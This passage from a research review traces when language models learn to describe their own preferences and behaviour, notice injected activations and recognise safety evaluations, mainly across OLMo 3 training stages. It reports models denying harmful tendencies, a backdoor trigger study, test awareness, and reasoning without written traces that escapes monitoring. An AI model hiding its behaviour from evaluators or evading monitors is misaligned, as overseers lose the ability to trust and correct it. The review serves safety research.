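Here pᵢ is the weight of attribute i, and the fraction scales the attribute's value to between 0 and 1. Suppose Samsa's weights are −100 for noise and 40 for capacity, and two machines differ only in these attributes. A machine with noise .2 and capacity .5 is worth −20 + 20 = 0. One with noise .6 and capacity 1 is worth −60 + 40 = −20, so the model should choose the first.

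The researchers trained adapters on such choices without ever showing the model the weights. In separate conversations, they asked it to choose on a character's behalf and to state how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They inferred the weights behind its choices by logistic regression, then calculated two correlations: between these inferred weights and the hidden ones, and between the stated weights and the inferred ones. For Qwen3-32B, the results were:

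| Fine-tuning checkpoint | Choices match hidden preferences | Reports match choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | .82 | .25 |
| 3000 | .92 | .83 |

By checkpoint 1000 the model chose well but described its choices poorly. By checkpoint 3000 it also described them well, although training had never rewarded accurate reports.

Before fine-tuning, however, the model's reports already matched its choices moderately well, probably because both followed common sense, such as preferring a quiet washing machine. Learning arbitrary preferences broke this match, and further training restored it.

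The delay also depends on whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. When the same checkpoints did so, their reports matched their choices fairly well throughout. This evaluation covered a single run, but it suggests that the early checkpoints already had the information and couldn't use it in an immediate answer. Written reasoning may have let the model infer its weights from choices it imagined making.

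### Why the reports improved

A network processes text in layers, each building on the output of the one before. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's changes layer by layer, the late checkpoint responded 5 to 6 layers earlier than the early one, in a network of 64 layers. The preferences seemed to have moved toward the start of the network. The researchers suggest that the existing machinery for putting information into words can only use preferences stored early enough. Information added in later layers could still affect a choice between A and B, but it would come too late for the model to report it.

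The researchers tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and normally failed to report its preferences. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate. Training only later layers produced reports that were unrelated to its choices or negatively correlated with them. This is better evidence than the comparison of checkpoints, because they controlled where the model could store the preferences.

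They also trained 32 pairs of small adapters on new characters, with one adapter in each pair trained on top of the early checkpoint and the other on top of the late one. They then estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. Reporting relied most on layer 38 at both checkpoints, while choosing relied most on layer 49 at the early checkpoint and layer 38 at the late one. The overlap between the parts used for the two tasks averaged .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the others, on a scale where 1 means identical. The two groups' scores overlapped too much to identify individual accurate reporters reliably.

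The 4B and 8B Qwen3 models learned to choose well, but their reports of their preferences correlated negatively with their choices. The researchers have no firm explanation, but speculate that small models store preferences only in later layers, since the 14B model showed a similar pattern when its later layers could change. But if the reports simply couldn't draw on those layers, one would expect correlations near zero, not negative ones.

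The delay did not appear in Gemma 4 either. Across 15 training configurations, some 31B models learned both to choose well and to report accurately, and the two abilities improved together. In the other runs with good choices, the reports stayed poor. One 31B model that reported accurately stored its preferences in early layers, so the link between early storage and accurate reports may be more general than the delay. The Qwen3-32B run may also be unusual, because the researchers selected its settings from 15 candidates partly for accurate reports.

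It is debatable how much this ability involves introspection. Singh and colleagues point out that in an earlier study with the same design, fine-tuning may have stored facts about the preferences, which the model then looked up. The overlap between choosing and reporting shows that accurate reports tend to depend on the same information as the choices, but that information could be a stored fact such as "Gregor Samsa hates noise".

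### Behaviors that models report almost at once

Models can report some behaviors as soon as they learn them, or shortly after. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) follows a model as it learns a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, the behavior was switching to French. At steps 10 and 100, the model had not yet learned the behavior and almost never reported it. By step 120, it had learned the behavior and reported it more than half the time, so any delay between learning and reporting was shorter than 20 steps.

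One possible reason for the difference is how much the model has to report. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to prefer risky gambles, using the smallest possible adapter on a single layer. The trained model described itself as risk-seeking in every test. Adding one fixed vector to the original model's activations had the same effect. A single vector that favors "risk" could change both the model's gambles and its answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", but it can't encode the preferences of 100 characters.

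The simplicity of this mechanism also makes the self-description less impressive, because a vector that makes the word "risk" more likely everywhere would produce the correct answer even if the model had no information about its own gambles. An experiment by Naphade and colleagues has a similar weakness. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer prompts with arbitrary labels, and it could then say what its first or second word would be. But they allowed only those labels as answers, so a model could also score well by ignoring the question and giving its trained response.

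Self-description may not appear all at once, either, as a model could start to describe one of its behaviors long before another. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risky choices and for writing insecure code were nearly unrelated. A vector from one domain produced accurate self-descriptions in the other only 10% to 22% of the time.

### Self-explanations at each stage of OLMo 3

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) contains the only comparison across ordinary training stages, and it measures how useful a model's explanations are. It is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, if a model predicts that an employee will soon quit and explains that she just joined the company, an observer would expect a different answer for a similar employee who has been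 there longer.

Other language models played the observer. Each saw the original question and answer, then predicted the model's answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 33%, because the error rate falls by a third, from 30% to 20%. The NSG is 0 if explanations don't change accuracy and negative if they lower it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. All 18 finished models in the main study had a positive NSG, between 11% and 37%.

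The OLMo 3 tests covered the 7B and 32B models from the end of pretraining onward. The NSG stayed flat or fell between the end of pretraining and the final base model, even though midtraining includes instructions and written-out reasoning. It then rose through post-training in both the Think and Instruct versions. The 32B Think model had the highest NSG, 34.3%, after its extended RLVR.

The one clear exception to the rise was the Instruct SFT, which follows the Think SFT and uses data without long reasoning. It lowered the NSG below that of the checkpoint it started from. The effect of SFT therefore depends on the data, so it would be misleading to say that the ability "appears at SFT". If the threshold for having the ability were set between the two NSG values, the ability would appear during the Think SFT, disappear during the Instruct SFT, and possibly return during DPO or RLVR.

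The rise during post-training could have causes other than better self-knowledge. A model that often changes its answer at random is hard to predict, however good its explanations are. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question could reach an NSG of only 77.8%. If post-training makes a model's answers more consistent, its NSG can rise even if its explanations don't improve. Base models may also be worse at writing an explanation in the required format.

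Above all, a plausible explanation can be useful whoever writes it. The researchers replaced each model's explanations with those of models from other families that had given the same answer:

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
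| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were consistently better, but other models' explanations provided about 90% of the benefit. Some of the remaining advantage may come from hidden written reasoning that only the model had seen, though Gemma 3, which doesn't use such reasoning, also had an advantage. The OLMo 3 comparison doesn't include other models' explanations as a control, so most of the rise it found could reflect a growing ability to write sensible explanations, and privileged access may contribute little or nothing.

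A good average can also hide serious failures. Between 6% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a self-driving car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

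Blandfort and Pawar make the strongest case that self-descriptions are generic. They measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, misusing a tool or lying, across the different situations in nine evaluations. They then compared these rates with several kinds of prediction:

| Source of the prediction | With only a description of the situation | With the exact test questions |
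|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | .04 | .24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | .16 | .28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | .10 | .35 |

The numbers are correlations with the model's actual behavior. Seeing the test questions helped, but asking models about themselves did not. The last row slightly overstates this, because an average of several predictions is usually more accurate than any one of them. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers correlated .27 with its own behavior and .25 with that of other models.

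Models gave more flattering answers when asked about "you" than about AI agents in general, estimating rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower. Larger, more recent models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

Despite these failures, there was probably something for the models to know about themselves. The researchers estimate that almost all of the reliable variation on some agentic tests was specific to the model, compared with only about 4% on tests of academic knowledge, because models mostly found the same subjects hard.

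These questions may be harder than those in *Looking Inward*. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network can compute the second character of a reply while it processes the prompt, but that no single computation contains its rate of sycophancy over hundreds of prompts. To know that rate, a model would need something like a record of its past behavior. Their results and the earlier finding of an advantage in self-prediction can therefore both be correct.

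A model might also have information about its own behavior but not report it. On some tests of harmful behavior, models gave almost the same denial for every situation. Indirect questions recovered some of the signal on those tests, but no method revealed detailed self-knowledge in general. These results don't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

When the models saw the exact questions, their self-predictions also contained a little information that the average behavior of other models did not (a partial correlation of .12). This could reflect a better reading of the questions, so it is not clear evidence of self-knowledge.

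If a model's self-descriptions mostly describe AI assistants in general, they could become more accurate during training without any gain in self-knowledge. The model can learn more about AI assistants, or post-training can make it behave more like one, so that an unchanged description fits it better. Asking every checkpoint the same questions about AI agents in general would reveal both effects.

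### Whether reports keep up with behavior

A model's behavior changes throughout training, so a self-description that was once correct can become outdated. *Looking Inward* tested this by changing the behavior of a GPT-4o model already trained to predict itself. The model was fine-tuned on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies, without any new self-prediction examples. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

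In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem for explanations. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as "Hint: A", and asked whether its answer would change without the hint. They trained it on correct explanations of its original behavior while penalizing changes to that behavior. Some answers changed anyway, so some of the explanations in the training data were no longer correct.

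On new questions where the old and new behavior differed, the model's explanations matched the new behavior, rather than these outdated explanations, 79% of the time. The match rate was 82% for moral judgments about stories from Reddit and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the model's behavior changed much more, and its explanations matched the original model better than the current one.

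The researchers think that the training explanations must stay roughly in line with what the model currently does. When they kept updating the explanations but deliberately made some of them wrong, the method worked when 70% were correct and failed when 60% were. This threshold is not universal, because Qwen still learned to explain itself better than it explained Llama when trained on explanations of Llama's behavior, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions. However, its accuracy on its own behavior was 69% instead of 88%.

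The ability also extended to new behavior. Guo and colleagues kept the original explanation training and added nonsense questions with answers but no explanations. The model then correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to these questions and 79.8% of its answers to nonsense questions it had never seen. A model without the nonsense training explained this behavior no better than chance. When the researchers mixed in realistic training data, such as user conversations or examples of refusals, the model's explanations also shifted with its behavior.

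In the model trained with the penalty, transferring activations from one prompt to another changed the answer and the explanation in similar ways (correlation .89). The correlation was .53 in the model trained without the penalty. Like Atkinson and colleagues' experiments, this suggests that reports are accurate when they use the same internal information as the behavior they describe.

Blandfort and Pawar had less success when they fine-tuned models on records of their own behavior. The training changed that behavior, so the models' reports partly described their behavior before training. These models learned how often they behaved in certain ways across many situations, whereas Guo and colleagues' model explained its response to one prompt at a time. An explanation linked to the computation behind an answer can change automatically when that computation does, unlike a memorized frequency.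 In ordinary training, researchers could compare each checkpoint's reports with its own behavior and with that of earlier checkpoints. Reports that best match an earlier checkpoint would be out of date.

Broad self-assessments can also change along with behavior. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models described themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning made them so, and as less harmful after further training largely reversed the change. The prompt contained no examples of the behavior. These were large changes in general character, which are probably easier to describe than a particular tendency. A model that had learned to deceive its evaluators could detect such a change and still deny it.

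## Measuring whether a model notices changes in its own activations

When a model describes its own behavior, it may be relying on general knowledge of AI assistants. To rule this out, researchers can change the model's activations while it processes text and ask whether it detects a change. The text is the same either way, so the model can't get the answer from the text or from what it learned in training.

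### Concept injection

The best-known test of this kind is concept injection, which Jack Lindsey introduced in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran it on open models in five steps:

1. They give the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and record its activations h at one layer.
2. They subtract h̄, the average activations for 100 unrelated words. The difference, v = h − h̄, is the vector for bread.
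3. They tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" and will do so in half of the trials. Then they ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. In injection trials, they add the vector to the activations at that layer, multiplied by a strength α: h ← h + αv. In control trials, they add nothing.
5. They compare the hit rate, the share of injection trials in which the model reports a thought, with the false-alarm rate, the same share for control trials.

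A model that reports a thought in 40% of trials with altered activations and 40% of trials with unaltered ones has shown no ability to notice the change. The useful measure is therefore the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

When Lindsey injected a concept into the activations of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the models detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. They reported the injection before the concept had visibly affected their answer, so they couldn't have inferred it from their own words.

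### Detecting a change and naming it

Naming the concept is less impressive than it seems, because the bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely. Once a model starts to say what its thought is about, the vector alone may produce the right answer. Detection is harder to explain this way, because the vector doesn't obviously make "yes" more likely than "no".

Researchers can test whether a model can name an injected concept, separately from whether it notices the injection, by writing the start of its answer up to the point where the concept should appear. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) did this with two Mamba-type models. Injecting "lightning" raised that word's rank from 18,967th to first in one model and from 25,338th to first in the other. Across the concepts tested, the injected word ranked first in 49 of 101 cases for Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 for Nemotron.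 Neither model had to notice the injection, because the researchers had already written that there was one.

Detection and naming also depend on different parts of the network. In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues got the most detections by injecting concepts into the middle layers, while naming improved toward the late layers. A timeline should therefore date detection and naming separately.

### Detection at each training stage

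Base models fail the test because they raise many false alarms. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported a thought in 42.3% of control trials and about as often in injection trials, so it scored −2.7 points. Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B. After SFT, OLMo still raised many false alarms and scored −11.5. After DPO, its false-alarm rate fell to about zero and its score rose to +9.8.

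To find out what DPO had contributed, the researchers trained their own versions with LoRA on 5,000 pairs of responses from OLMo's DPO data:

| Training | Starting model | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | SFT checkpoint | +14.4 |
| Standard DPO | Base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with half the pairs swapped at random | SFT checkpoint | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | SFT checkpoint | −13.5 |
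| DPO with every pair swapped | SFT checkpoint | −21.8 |

Training on the preferred responses alone did not help. The model had to learn to favor them over worse ones, as it does in DPO. The topic of the data hardly mattered. The score stayed above +8 when any one domain, such as safety or math, was left out, and training on any single domain also gave a positive score. Math pairs alone gave +7.8, so the gain did not depend on data about introspection.

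DPO on the base model produced a positive score, so SFT is not a prerequisite for this ability. SFT may still help, since the same DPO data gave a higher score when training started from the SFT checkpoint. OLMo's base model had already been trained on instructions during midtraining, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could develop this ability without them. It also doesn't show whether detection depends on another ability that first appears at SFT, such as OLMo's greater certainty on its own text.

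DPO doesn't always have such a clear effect. When DPO was run from the SFT checkpoint with a different setting for how far the model could move from its starting point, the score was −0.3. DPO on Gemma's base model reached only +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished version, so something else in Google's post-training must also raise the score.

### How much is the loss of a habit

OLMo's score rose by 21.3 points between SFT and DPO. A model that never said yes would score 0, because it would have no hits and no false alarms. Saying yes less often could therefore explain the rise from −11.5 to 0, just over half of the total, even if the model noticed nothing at either stage.

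The score of −11.5 may not reflect detection, because incoherent answers counted as "no" and strong injections can make answers incoherent. Suppose a model says "yes" in half of all control trials, and the injection garbles a fifth of its answers. Its hit rate would be 40% and its score −10, even though it can't tell injection trials from control trials.

The habit probably didn't hide an ability as strong as the one the model had after DPO. In signal detection theory, a model answers "yes" when its evidence exceeds a cutoff. Suppose the DPO checkpoint has 1% false alarms and 10.8% hits, and that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread in trials with and without an injection. If the model lowered its cutoff until it had 40% false alarms, its hit rate would rise to about 80%. The SFT checkpoint's hit rate was below its false-alarm rate, so its answers must have been less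 sensitive to injections.

However, the lost habit might explain the whole change in another way. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online analysis of 14 open models, found that injecting a concept tends to shift confident answers toward uncertainty, even for questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" Averaged over the models, the shift toward "yes" was no larger for the question about injected thoughts than for factual questions like this one. If OLMo said yes in more than half of the control trials after SFT, an injection would make it say yes less often. Once DPO had taught it to say no, the same injection would make it say yes more often. The score would change from negative to positive even if the model detected nothing.

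A pull toward uncertainty can't explain the best results in Gemma, because it raises the chance of "yes" to 50% at most. The finished Gemma detected 55 of 500 concepts in at least 90% of trials, including garlic in 100%, with no false alarms. But OLMo's +9.8 is small enough that uncertainty could account for it. Repeating the factual questions at each OLMo checkpoint, with the same injections, would help settle whether it does.

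Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, ran a similar check with a different kind of disturbance. They either set a random share of one sentence's activations to zero (dropout) or added random numbers to them (noise), then asked the model whether the activations had been disturbed and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The OLMo 3.1 32B base model answered at chance with or without a disturbance. After SFT, the model said "yes" more often as the disturbance got stronger. DPO made "yes" less common, but it also did so for questions with no right answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. The researchers conclude that DPO raised the model's cutoff for saying "yes" without making it less sensitive to the disturbance.

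The same model family first reports noise at SFT and injected concepts at DPO. But one test compares answer probabilities and the other requires a written reply, so these results don't show which ability appeared first.

### Detection that refusal training hides

A model may also notice an injection and deny it. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. They estimated a "refusal direction" r for each layer of Gemma 3 27B from the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then removed some or all of the activations' component along it:

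h′ = h − w × (h · r / |r|²) × r

Setting w = 1 removes everything along r. At an injection strength of 2, this edit raised Gemma's hit rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which Gemma detected the concept and named it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned five finished models with DPO to prefer answers such as "something in me plays the same role" (as a feeling) over flat denials. All five then detected injections of the same strength better than before, and false alarms stayed near zero. When the researchers instead trained the models to sound emotional, false alarms increased greatly.

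Besides refusal, features in Gemma's later layers also hold detection back by promoting "no" by default. An injected concept activates many features in earlier layers, which suppress the later ones and allow the model to say yes. Returning the later features to their normal values during an injection reduced the hit rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. This mechanism was much weaker in the base model, so post-training seems to build part of the model's ability to detect injections as well as part of its tendency to deny them. Removing the refusal direction left the mechanism in place, but may have let the model use evidence that it normally ignores.

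Asking a model directly therefore shows when it is both able and willing to report a change. If the ability counts as present at 50% hits, the released Gemma lacks it, but the same model has it after the edit. A developer who trained a model to deny having thoughts just as it became able to detect them might never see the onset. The edit made less difference in OLMo, where the average gain at strength 2 was negligible and the largest gain at any setting was 14.6 points. OLMo's SFT checkpoint also failed because of false alarms rather than denials, so refusal is unlikely to have hidden an earlier onset there.

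The wording of the question can affect the result as much as refusal does. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about them, so the model could only use what remained in its stored activations. With a simple prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also explained how a model could access its earlier states and summarized Lindsey's findings, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

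Even when the model answered no, the researchers found signs of a "yes" inside it. They converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" peaked around layer 60 of 64 and then dropped sharply. The same explanation that improved this model's accuracy reduced Llama 3.3 70B's from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. No single prompt is likely to bring out the ability equally well at every checkpoint, so researchers should use several prompts, chosen in advance, to estimate when it appears in training.

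### Locating a disturbance during pretraining

Researchers can keep a model's tendency to say "yes" from raising its score by disturbing its activations on one of several sentences and asking which sentence it was. Fornasiere and colleagues found that OLMo's base model did better than chance at choosing between two sentences, and that every later stage exceeded 95%. Within the first stage of pretraining, accuracy stayed around chance for most of the run and rose only at the last checkpoints. The model had learned to answer simple questions about the two sentences much earlier, so learning the format doesn't fully explain the late rise.

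The researchers chose the disturbance strengths using the finished model, which may have disadvantaged early checkpoints. Accuracy was higher in the released base model than at the end of the first stage, so midtraining or the long-document stage probably contributed.

In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a probe to this kind of test. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences and added a vector to the activations for one of them, four times as long as a typical activation vector. Chance is 11.1%:

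| Checkpoint | Probe finds the sentence | Model names the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe could recover the information almost perfectly at the first trained checkpoint, long before the model could report it. Even on the untrained model, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. This is above chance because the researchers put a strong signal into the network, and even random weights pass some of it on to later words. The score therefore doesn't indicate a flaw in the test, as an above-chance score at step 0 usually would. In three other untrained networks, a probe could still find the disturbed sentence after 256 more tokens of text.

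A probe therefore can't usefully date this ability. It shows that the disturbance left a trace, which happens even without training, but the ability that develops is reading that trace out. The measured onset of this readout also depends on where researchers inject the vector. In the released base model, accuracy was 89.6% for an injection at layer 0 but 37.7% at layer 6. With a 50% threshold, the ability would appear before post-training for layer 0 but not for layer 6.

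| Test of OLMo 3 or 3.1 32B | First clear success |
|---|---|
| Probe for the disturbed sentence | Before training |
| Model chooses the disturbed sentence | Late in pretraining |
| Model says yes or no about noise or dropout | SFT |
| Model says yes or no about an injected concept | DPO |

All four concern a change in the same kind of activations, but their dates differ, so it would be misleading to give "noticing internal changes" a single place in an order of abilities.

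### A failed replication on Llama

An independent researcher tried to reproduce the Claude result on Llama 3.1 405B and had no successes in 400 injection trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection at once, named the concept and stayed coherent. Weak injections had no visible effect, and strong ones turned the text into nonsense. The researcher suspected that the ability depends on something specific to Anthropic's training.

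The best reply to the failed attempt is a much larger test of the same model. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Llama 3.1 405B. The model raised no false alarms in 50 control trials and detected up to 31.7% of injections, counting only coherent answers. The failed attempt used two concepts and a compressed copy of the model, but its choice of layers, 70 to 100, may have mattered most. In the larger test, detection was best at layer 30 and worst at layer 70, and at layer 80 the model named the right concept only 0.7% of the time. The failed attempt's 400 trials at such layers could easily have produced no successes even if the model had the ability.

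In the larger test, the models at many layers said yes as often when asked whether someone had injected a thought into another model as when asked about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where this happened less. At one of those layers, the other model they tested, Qwen3-235B, still said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate was higher than both, but part of that rate probably reflects a tendency to agree with strange claims.

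### Detection without content

Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer, but it named the injected concept correctly at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. When it named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is.

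They also replaced the "Ok" in the model's earlier reply with the injected word. At every layer, this improved naming more than detection, as one would expect if detection doesn't depend on identifying the concept. *Introspection or entropy?* also supports this. When asked about a particular concept, none of its 14 models leaned significantly more toward "yes" if that concept had been injected.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the strongest evidence on the other side. After the injection had stopped, they showed Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and asked for the number of the injected one. Because the answer was a number, a lingering tendency to say "death" wouldn't help the model choose correctly. With the best prompt, the answer read from activations near the last layer was correct 99.9% of the time when the injected concept was "programming" and 89%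 of the time when it was "death", but never when it was "cats" or "bread".

Overall, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, where guessing would give 0 and perfect identification log₂ 9 = 3.17. This shows that the model retained information about content and could match it to a list. But the researchers concede that the injected concept may simply have stayed active and made its entry on the list stand out. The reply therefore refutes the claim that content is unavailable, but not the claim that models detect injections without using it.

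### A general alarm

Singh and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a model could pass the usual test just by noticing that something is odd, since an injection is the only unusual thing that can happen. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but the researchers left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the usual test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

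One reply is that the test requires more than noticing. A prompt about an obsession also changes the model's activations, so a model may correctly notice an unusual state without knowing where it came from, as people can notice a mood without knowing its cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could really monitor its internal states without knowing their source, and that the injection test requires privileged access by design. They object to the stronger claims that models specifically detect interventions on their activations or form representations about their own representations. Dating when a model can report an internal change doesn't require either claim.

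In another of Lindsey's experiments, the Claude models showed some ability to distinguish text from injected concepts, repeating a sentence correctly while naming a different concept injected over the same words. *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026) extends this test to models that process images, asking them to report the main object in a picture and any injected thought as separate answers.

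The October 2026 version of Fornasiere and colleagues' study provides the most direct evidence that models can detect more than how unusual their activations are. The researchers applied either dropout or noise to a model's activations for a sentence, leaving the text unchanged, and asked the model which disturbance they had used. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B recognized both more accurately as the disturbances became stronger. Given the labels "masking" for dropout and "jitter" for noise, Qwen3-32B correctly chose "jitter" in up to 86.7% of noise trials. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. A model that detected only how unusual its activations were could not have matched each disturbance to its name. OLMo 3.1 32B, however, stayed around chance on this task even after seeing labeled examples, so its public checkpoints can't show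 when such an ability develops.

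## Deciding when to run evaluations

Developers have to decide when to test a model for self-modeling abilities, then use the findings to decide which of its other test results to trust. Tests that rely on the model's account of itself, such as asking whether it would hide a mistake, provide little information until it can describe itself accurately. Behavioral tests, which record what the model does in a situation, may become less informative once it can recognize when it is being tested.

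The best time for both kinds of test would be after a model has learned to describe itself and before it has learned to recognize tests. OLMo 3 may never have gone through such a period. Its explanations of its own answers became more useful mainly during post-training, and it started to mention tests often at SFT. Even if a model does go through one, good behavior then is weak evidence about the released model, because later training can change how the model behaves.

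### Evaluation awareness at each stage of OLMo 3

Bharadwaj and Kirk gave OLMo 3 checkpoints the same 444 prompts, eight times each. The prompts were harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and scenarios in which someone misuses an AI agent. They then used another language model to check whether the written reasoning in each response mentioned the possibility that the model was being evaluated.

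| Stage | Checkpoints | Stated evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Five, from step 0 to 656,000 | About 1.2% at the end |
| SFT | Several | High, with a slight decline during the stage |
| DPO | One | Sharply lower |
| RLVR | Ten, from step 50 to 2,300 | About 1.5 times as high at the end as at the start |

The 1.2% figure covers only responses in which the model completed its reasoning in the required format. The share of such responses grew from 0% to 68% during pretraining, so the model was mostly learning the format.

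During RLVR, the model's awareness of being tested rose overall, with ups and downs that mostly occurred on all five sets of prompts at once. This suggests that the model's general tendency to suspect a test changed. The model mentioned tests least often on Fortress, which has the most realistic prompts, but the rate there grew the most, by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

Much of the rise at SFT probably comes from the training data. Bharadwaj and Kirk checked the training responses to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data. DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT responses, and 21% of them mention a possible test, compared with 8% of the preferred DPO responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones. OLMo 3 may therefore have learned to write "this could be a test" by imitating another model, much as it learned to call itself an AI. If so, the onset at SFT depends on which model's responses the developers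 chose to train on.

The fall at DPO is harder to explain. The preferred responses mention tests five times as often as the rejected ones, so awareness should have risen. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that it fell because only 8% of the preferred responses mention tests, well below the 21% in the SFT data. That would make sense if DPO trained the model to imitate the preferred responses, but it trains on how they differ from the rejected ones. The model may instead have picked up other features of the preferred responses that make such remarks less likely. Repeating DPO without the pairs that mention tests would show how much those pairs affect awareness.

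Imitating another model can't explain the rise during RLVR, because the model trains on its own answers at that stage. Ai2 has not released those answers, so the cause remains unknown. A similar rise occurred in OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model. *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (钟, 2026), a Chinese trade-press article, describes Apollo Research's tests on o3 checkpoints from reinforcement learning without any safety training. The share of responses to alignment tests that explicitly identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

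### Whether awareness changes refusals

Bharadwaj and Kirk took their method from a study by the company Goodfire and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In that study, models mentioned that they might be being tested in about 3% to 6% of responses, and they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses. Even at the top of both ranges, this difference would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1 point (6% × 18), assuming that awareness of being tested has no effect when the model doesn't mention it.

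The requests that look most like tests are often ones a model would refuse anyway, so part of the difference may not come from awareness. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore took responses to the same Fortress question and compared those that mentioned a test with those that didn't. The difference in refusals varied widely from checkpoint to checkpoint. It seemed to grow during RLVR but showed no clear trend during SFT.

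Small samples could produce much of this variation. Each checkpoint gave 800 responses to 100 Fortress prompts. If 5% of the responses mention a test, only 40 can be compared with the rest. At a refusal rate near 50%, the standard error for 40 independent responses is about 8 percentage points, which is larger than many of the effects the researchers were looking for.

### Recent findings on frontier models

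AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presents results from pre-release tests of frontier models. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning. Earlier in the year, Constantin reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were being tested.

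The 96% means that evaluators have very few runs in which this model showed no suspicion. It isn't comparable with the OLMo 3 figures because the tasks and scoring were different.

Reading a model's reasoning also reveals only what the model writes down. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, could solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing could presumably detect that it is being tested without writing this down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

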